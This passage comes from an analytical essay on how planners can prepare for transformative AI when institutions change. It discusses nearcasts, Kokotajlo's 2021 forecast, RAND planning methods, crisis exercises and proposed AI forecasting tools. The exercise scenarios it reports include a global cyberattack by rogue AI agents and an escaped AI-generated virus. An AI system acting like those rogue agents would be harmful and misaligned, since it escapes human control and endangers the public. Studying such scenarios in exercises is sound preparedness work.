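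The argument from high stakes is more contested. Karnofsky expected sudden scenarios to take most of the world by surprise, so the few people already paying attention could make an unusually large difference. In the strongest version of the argument, which Forethought sets out, AI may not change the world much before extremely advanced agents arrive, because progress will be too fast for other uses to spread. Planners would have the most influence in such a world, because they could predict the strategic background fairly well and few others would be working on the problem.

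Forethought doesn't find either part very convincing. Like Christiano, it replies to the first that technologies rarely improve in one great leap. On influence, it argues that planners can make an unusual difference in gradual scenarios too. Only people alive before an early change can prepare for it, and they can predict it better than they can predict later changes. Work on the later changes may also matter little, because huge numbers of AI researchers could eventually take it over. Forethought also thinks planners are often not well placed to help in a sudden scenario, whatever influence they might have in theory. It doesn't claim, though, that concentrating on sudden scenarios is clearly wrong.

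The disagreement is partly about how likely each scenario is and how much good work on it would do, and nobody has those numbers. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20% chance of a sudden scenario and an 80% chance of a gradual one. An hour of work on the sudden scenario is then the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good, if that scenario happened, as an hour on the gradual one would do if that happened instead. If the chances were even, any advantage would be enough. Planners can disagree about all of these figures without either side reasoning incorrectly.

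Despite these objections, simplicity is still a good reason to use a nearcast, as long as planners treat it as a first step, which is how Karnofsky presented it. His hope that people would learn from repeating the exercise is also still reasonable, but only if they do repeat it. Each repetition would update the institutions along with the technology, since "a world like today's" meant something different in 2022. A nearcast written in late 2026 would start with AI agents already doing part of a developer's research, courts receiving many more self-filed lawsuits, and a Pentagon that had fallen out with one of its main AI suppliers.

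The high-stakes argument holds in a narrower form. If transformative AI arrives within a year or two, most ministries probably won't have reorganised by then, so a planner can reasonably assume that they will work roughly as they do now. The planner can't assume the same about the developer, Magma. In the usual sudden scenario, capability rises quickly because AI does the developer's research, so Magma must already be organised very differently from a company in which people do it. Sudden change would also shorten the warning, so it is risky to hold the warning time fixed too.

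### How a 2021 forecast turned out

Planners who assume institutions will change have to guess how, and enough time has passed to check one such guess. Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It describes, year by year, a future in which AI affects politics and public debate as well as technology.

He predicted the technology very well. He foresaw popular chatbots, training runs that cost over $100 million, models that reason step by step, and broad restrictions on AI chip exports. He also expected 2026 to be the year AI assistants really arrived, which was about right. Some things happened sooner than he expected. He thought AI would play Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in an online league in 2022.

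The politics he predicted were much darker than what followed. In his 2026, companies and political movements study how audiences react and train AI to steer them towards approved opinions. The internet has split into a few territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, each with its own censorship and propaganda. People look back on 2021 as a golden age of open debate. Western governments are badly deadlocked because their politicians have been shaped by the same environment.

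Some of this came partly true:

- **Persuasion.** Training does make AI more persuasive in experiments, but most of the effect fades within months, and AI has not manipulated elections in the way many people predicted.
- **Regulation.** Kokotajlo expected patchy, poorly enforced rules against AI propaganda. By 2025 more than half of American states had passed laws on deepfakes in elections, with varying requirements, and a federal judge had struck down California's.
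- **Separate territories.** Russia has blocked several Western platforms, and many left-leaning users moved from X to Bluesky. But Russia did this mostly with ordinary blocking, and the split at X had more to do with its new owner, Elon Musk, than with AI. Kokotajlo also expected the Western right to have worse technology, whereas Musk, who campaigned for Trump in 2024, owns both X and a leading AI developer.
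- **Deadlock.** American politics is bitterly divided, but it was in 2021 too, and nobody has shown that AI made it much worse.

Kokotajlo focused on propaganda and gave little attention to slower changes inside institutions, such as courts struggling with AI-written filings or agencies testing AI on public comments.

This helps explain why people judge the essay so differently. Astral Codex Ten praises Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy", and Zvi calls the essay remarkably similar to the real 2026, while Narayanan and Kapoor were impressed only by its predictions about technology. The admirers seem to give those predictions more weight. The essay is also a story with few probabilities, so nobody can score it like an entry in a forecasting contest.

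Someone who predicted in 2021 that AI would leave politics and public institutions unchanged would have come closer than Kokotajlo on propaganda and elections, but would have missed the deepfake laws, the surge in court filings and the rise of AI companies as a political force. That prediction might count as slightly more accurate overall, but missing those changes could harm a plan more than being wrong about propaganda would, if the plan depended on the Pentagon and its AI suppliers staying on good terms.

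In a footnote to his 2022 article, Karnofsky wrote that he generally trusts predictions about what technology will be able to do at a given price more than predictions about which products people will use or how their lives will change. Kokotajlo's record fits this view well. But one essay is a small sample, and the period was a fairly easy test. For most of those five years, AI agents couldn't do a day's work without help, so institutions had little reason to reorganise around them.

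## How can planners allow for institutions that will change?

Kokotajlo's record suggests that planners will often guess wrong about how institutions change, but they can still work out which changes would ruin their plans and watch for them. RAND, an American policy research institute, has developed two methods for doing this, one that can be done on paper and another that usually requires a computer model.

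### Assumption-based planning

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method they developed for the US Army, which was trying to plan 25 to 30 years ahead. The army had been extrapolating trends, and then the Soviet empire collapsed. The new method starts from an existing plan and looks for ways it could fail. Dewar, in his later book *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the five steps with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio:

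1. List the assumptions. The guest is free on Friday, the evening will be warm and the car works.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan depends heavily on them, and vulnerable, meaning a plausible event could overturn them in time to matter. A spouse will almost certainly be free for a birthday dinner, but a first date may not be.
3. Set signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is failing. A forecast of rain on Friday morning is one.
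4. Take shaping actions, which try to control whether the assumption holds. The host could book a table and have the car repaired.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption to fail anyway. The host could ask a neighbour beforehand about borrowing a car.

Listing the assumptions is hard because people rarely write down what they take for granted. One of Dewar's examples is "Life will go on pretty much as it has for the last few years", which is close to the assumption Lizka Vaintrob found in discussions of AI risk. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to be relying on the economic boom to continue. He was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

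Dewar and colleagues wanted to stop experts from extrapolating, so they asked 16 of them to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. The experts had to guess the army's new role, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter. Someone planning for AI could ask officials to do the same exercise, imagining their own ministry in 2032. Good questions would include "Does a person still read each order before signing it?" and "Could the ministry change its AI supplier within a month?"

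### A regulator that needs two years

Suppose AI companies agree to hold back any dangerous model for two years because planners think regulators need that long to act. The table uses invented figures to apply the method to the planners' assumption.

| Part of the method | Result |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The regulator takes two years from learning about a dangerous model to issuing a binding order |
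| Why the plan depends on it | If the regulator takes three years, nothing restrains the companies in the third |
| What could overturn it | AI or emergency powers could speed the regulator up, while lawsuits, staff cuts or a flood of comments could slow it down |
| Signpost | The time from a company's incident report to the published order |
| Threshold | Three of the last four orders took less than one year, or three took more than three |
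| Shaping action | Ask the legislature to let the regulator issue temporary 90-day orders |
| Hedge | Add a clause that extends the companies' delay by a year if the regulator hasn't decided |

Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake. Drafting time would be a bad signpost here because it can fall without the order coming any sooner. The regulator could also improve its record by claiming it noticed a problem late. The measurement should therefore start from a date that somebody else records, such as the date of the company's report.

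The threshold uses four orders because one fast order may be luck. Suppose one order in five already takes less than a year. The chance that at least one of the next four does so is 59%, but the chance that at least three do is under 3%. If the regulator became faster, so that four orders in five took less than a year, the threshold would be met 82% of the time.

But waiting for four orders could take longer than the decisive period. The planner could get an earlier sign from a drill that times how long staff take to prepare a legally valid order in response to an invented incident. The drill leaves out lobbying and real lawsuits, so the true time will probably be longer.

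Some changes have no single clear sign. Participants at an army workshop tried hard to find one event that would show the army was no longer a main keeper of world stability, and failed. Planners at the oil company Shell had more success. Shell was considering an expensive gas platform that might lose money if Europe bought more Soviet gas, so they looked for people who might lead a Soviet opening to the West. They identified Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, and in 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. An appointment may similarly show that a ministry is about to change, long before the change appears in its average decision time.

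The evidence that the method works comes mostly from its developers' own experience. Dewar says that applying it typically reveals at least one or two important assumptions that planners had overlooked, but admits that the surprises it has prevented are hard to count.

### Robust decision-making

When many uncertainties interact, planners can use robust decision-making. This method looks for a plan that does tolerably well in a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the likeliest one. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a cycle of four steps:

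1. The people making the decision set out their goals, options and uncertainties.
2. Analysts run a computer model of the plan hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which the plan fails.
4. They compare ways of fixing it, and then test the revised plan.

In 2007 RAND used this method on the long-range plan of a Southern California water agency, which had not considered climate change. The plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate in about 120 of 200 simulated cases. This happened when less rain fell, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change also affected imported water more than expected. The researchers then tested a version that kept the plan's early steps but had the agency check every five years whether supply was falling too far behind demand, and adjust the plan if so.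 The number of expensive cases fell to about 30.

These counts aren't probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each case is. The improvement also depends on the agency changing course when the check shows that it should.

Lempert and colleagues' other example depended on how an institution would behave. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks, and in 2007 it debated whether to continue. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that continuing the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that, without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied that assumption, along with 16 others, and found that the guarantee saved money if Congress compensated the uninsured at almost any level above zero. Congress renewed the guarantee, though it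 is hard to tell how much the analysis influenced the decision.

Magma's planners could use the same reasoning when they don't know whether the government will respond in time. The scores below are invented, and 100 is the best possible outcome. Regret is the difference between a plan's score and the score of the best available plan in the same future.

| Plan | Score if government is late | Score if government is in time | Largest regret |
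|---|---|---|---|
| Magma acts alone | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Magma relies on the government | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Magma acts, but hands over if drills show the government is ready | 55 | 80 | 10 |

Once the outcome is known, the mixed plan is never the best, but it always scores within 10 points of the best. It has the highest expected score if the chance of the government being in time is between 20% and about 82%. Two planners who put that chance at 30% and 70% could therefore choose the same plan despite their disagreement. A planner who is 90% sure the government will be late should have Magma act alone.

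The forum post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes using robust decision-making for AI policy, with thousands of generated scenarios. Lempert (2025) explains in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the method is still used for climate decisions. But a water agency can check its model against decades of rainfall records, and nobody has a comparable model of how a parliament responds to AI. Running a poor model thousands of times would mainly make its results look more reliable than they are. A small table like this one at least lets readers see and dispute every assumption.

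### Exercises with AI opponents

RAND has also run a series of exercises, called *Infinite Potential*, in which people respond to crises involving very advanced AI. RAND's Rich Girven describes them as a way to rehearse a response before a crisis. One *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs in which players advised the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Another (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus had escaped and caused a pandemic, while governments and other groups raced to get similar weapons.

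A third scenario concerns how long a government takes to act. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual processes.

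The two years a regulator takes to issue an order are therefore partly a choice. Frightened leaders might cut that to two weeks by skipping legal review and outside testing. These orders would pass the planner's threshold even though the regulator had become less careful rather than more capable. So the planner should also record which steps each fast order skipped.

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had NATO defence attachés play against a Russian side run by AI in an imaginary Arctic crisis. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes the AI as an off-the-shelf system with a little extra prompting and a weighted model of Russia's priorities, institutional pressures and limits on escalation. The institute was testing whether AI could play a credible opponent, not assessing the attachés' decisions, so the game provides little evidence of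 how well officials would cope with an enemy that used AI.

Researchers disagree about what they can learn from such games. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that games played by language models provide data about the models, not about the human behaviour behind wars. But *AI Arms and Influence*, which reports Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises, argues that simulations could become a powerful tool once researchers know where models do and don't reason like human strategists. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compare six models' choices and explanations with human results in four crisis simulations.

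The criticism seems stronger for institutions than for individual leaders. A ministry may be slow because two departments both claim a decision or because the only qualified lawyer is on leave, and a model playing the ministry will probably leave out such causes of delay. The regulator's own drills would include them. If half the teams in a drill had AI advisers, the regulator could also see whether the advisers saved time and whether the orders got better or worse.

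### Tools that could improve institutions early

Planners can also try to influence which changes come first. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes tools that AI could soon make possible. One would show anyone reading a claim how often its source had been right about that subject. A minister reading a company's claim that its new model is safe might see that two of the company's last nine safety claims had proved false.

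Other tools would help rivals make agreements. Suppose two AI companies would each pause if the other did, but neither wants to reveal the longest pause it could accept. Each could give its limit to a neutral AI system in confidence, and the system could tell them only that both would accept three months. A monitoring system could then inspect both companies' training records and report whether either had broken the agreement, without revealing their methods. Both companies would have to trust these systems, and a company could still cheat by training a model on computers it hadn't disclosed.

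Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a companion piece on strategic awareness, explains how forecasting on request would work. Suppose an official asks whether the regulator will act in time. The system turns this into several questions with definite answers, such as whether the regulator will issue a binding order on an AI model before July 2028. For each one, it looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for other evidence and estimates a probability. It then explains the results and why they might not answer the official's original question. For example, the regulator could meet the deadline with an order too narrow to change anything.

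Forethought thinks developers could already build a basic version, because AI forecasts about as well as strong human forecasters. The system would be least reliable on questions with few precedents, and these are often the most important ones.

The accuracy of AI forecasts is fairly easy to test. Developers can wait to see what happens, or take a model trained only on text from before a certain date and have it predict what happened next. But accurate forecasts don't always lead to better decisions. To test whether they do, an agency could give the tool to half its planning teams, chosen at random, and a year later compare how often each group had corrected a failing plan in time. If the teams with the tool made better forecasts but no better decisions, a lack of good forecasts wasn't the agency's main problem.

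Forethought also sketches a tool that would play out a policy hundreds of times, with AI systems acting as the people involved and another AI deciding what happens. An official could explore many more futures this way than in a workshop. But nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and a bias in the AI that decides what happens would affect every run.

### Objections to the tools

These tools could help schemers as much as the public. A leader who wanted to stay in office illegally could ask which officials were most likely to refuse an order. If better forecasts need ever more computing power, the rich could also use them to outmanoeuvre everybody else. Forethought raises both dangers. It argues that the tools should be widely available, because people are harder to manipulate when they can all see the same analysis. It expects the tools to do more good than harm but says this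 is a judgement call. The argument for wide access is weaker where secret information matters, because an intelligence agency can add files to a public tool that a newspaper can't see.

Another objection is that there is little point in building the tools now because they may soon be easy to build. Lukas Finnveden and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from April 2026, that as AI does more software development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. The difficult part will be getting people to trust and use the right ones, and checking answers on subjects where nobody can easily tell what is true.

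They still recommend starting now, partly because some of the work takes time no matter how good AI gets. Somebody has to collect examples of wise human decisions, for instance, or record how researchers discuss a problem. A forecasting tool needs five years to build a five-year record, even if AI can write the software in an afternoon.

Starting early risks what Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt call trust lock-in: a mediocre or slanted tool could win people's trust first and then steer them away from better ones. But they argue that some tool will come first anyway, so it would be bad if everyone who worried about this held back. They recommend open systems that outsiders can audit, and suggest that organisations with good incentives but little money could evaluate other people's tools instead of building their own.

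Pushing governments to adopt AI could make them more dependent on it. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, lists slow adoption as a cause of national decline and excessive adoption as a way people could lose their role in decisions. Vaintrob, who wants the US government to adopt AI faster, accepts that even steady adoption could make officials less alert to the risks. She suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it, and keeping backup systems and staff who could take over. She prefers a few simple safeguards because agencies drop burdensome ones in a crisis.

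These measures would reduce dependence on AI but not end it. An agency that uses AI to make 100,000 decisions a day can't afford enough staff to make them all by hand, but it may be able to keep enough for the urgent ones.

### If government fails or rushes

Vaintrob also asks what to do if the US government doesn't adopt AI well. She describes two possibilities that she considers worryingly probable and neglected.

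In the scenario she calls state capacity collapse, the federal government becomes largely ineffective. She suggests preparing by building up independent auditors who could do some of a regulator's work, with or without federal authority. Other countries, such as Britain or the Netherlands, could set up institutions to govern AI, perhaps jointly. Safety specialists could work directly with AI companies on their internal rules, help those companies coordinate, and put more effort into technical solutions than into policy.

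Most of these substitutes would have little enforcement power. A British institute could announce that a Californian company's model was dangerous, but it couldn't stop the company from training it. A company could also abandon a voluntary agreement when a rival pulled ahead. Foreign governments have some leverage because they can restrict sales in their own markets, and because a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. A weakened American government might still interfere, since it could lose the expertise to inspect models but keep the power to punish a company it disliked.

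Alternatively, the government could adopt AI slowly for years and then rush after a crisis. Vaintrob suggests preparing standby teams of experts that agencies could borrow. One route is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies temporarily take staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits. People outside government could also write procedures for adopting AI quickly but fairly safely, develop tools that already meet agencies' requirements, and train officials. If these outsiders kept testing the leading models, agencies buying in a hurry would have some independent results to go by.

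Many of the best AI engineers work for commercial companies, so the Act doesn't cover them, and borrowing them would create conflicts of interest anyway. Experts without security clearances might also spend most of the crisis waiting for them. An agency could avoid some of this delay by clearing 30 people now and including them in its drills. If tools are ready to install within a week, ministers may rush to use them and see less need to test them. So the preparations should include a short list of jobs for which agencies shouldn't use the tools, however urgent the crisis.

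### Steps that make sense either way

RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk appears. Few steps meet that standard exactly, since even a drill takes up officials' time. But several would be useful whether institutions change a little or a lot:

| Step | If institutions change little | If institutions change a lot |
|---|---|---|
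| Record when a regulator learns of each problem, when it acts and which checks it skips | Officials can see where the two years go | Planners notice the change early and can tell whether it came from cutting review |
| Draft emergency orders in advance and hold drills | The regulator saves time it would otherwise lose | Staff have practised before the warnings get shorter |
| Fund independent testers and get them security clearances | Officials don't have to rely on companies' claims | The testers can audit companies if government fails, or help an agency that is rushing |
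| Keep technical staff who can work without any one AI supplier | The agency can question what it is buying | The agency can keep working if a system fails or a supplier withdraws it |

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies similar reasoning to national strategy. It argues that, whatever course AI takes, the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster and keeping its long-term options open rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. People who believe the first country to build AGI will dominate the others would find this too cautious. The players in RAND's exercise likewise wanted different responses because they disagreed about what AGI would do.

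Other steps make sense only if institutions change in a particular way, so planners should wait for signs of that change before taking them. For example, a regulator might abolish a stage of legal review because AI seems to have made it unnecessary, or hand its inspections to private auditors because its own staff can't keep up. Both would be hard to reverse. If the regulator dismissed its reviewers after one unusually fast year, hiring and training replacements could take several years.
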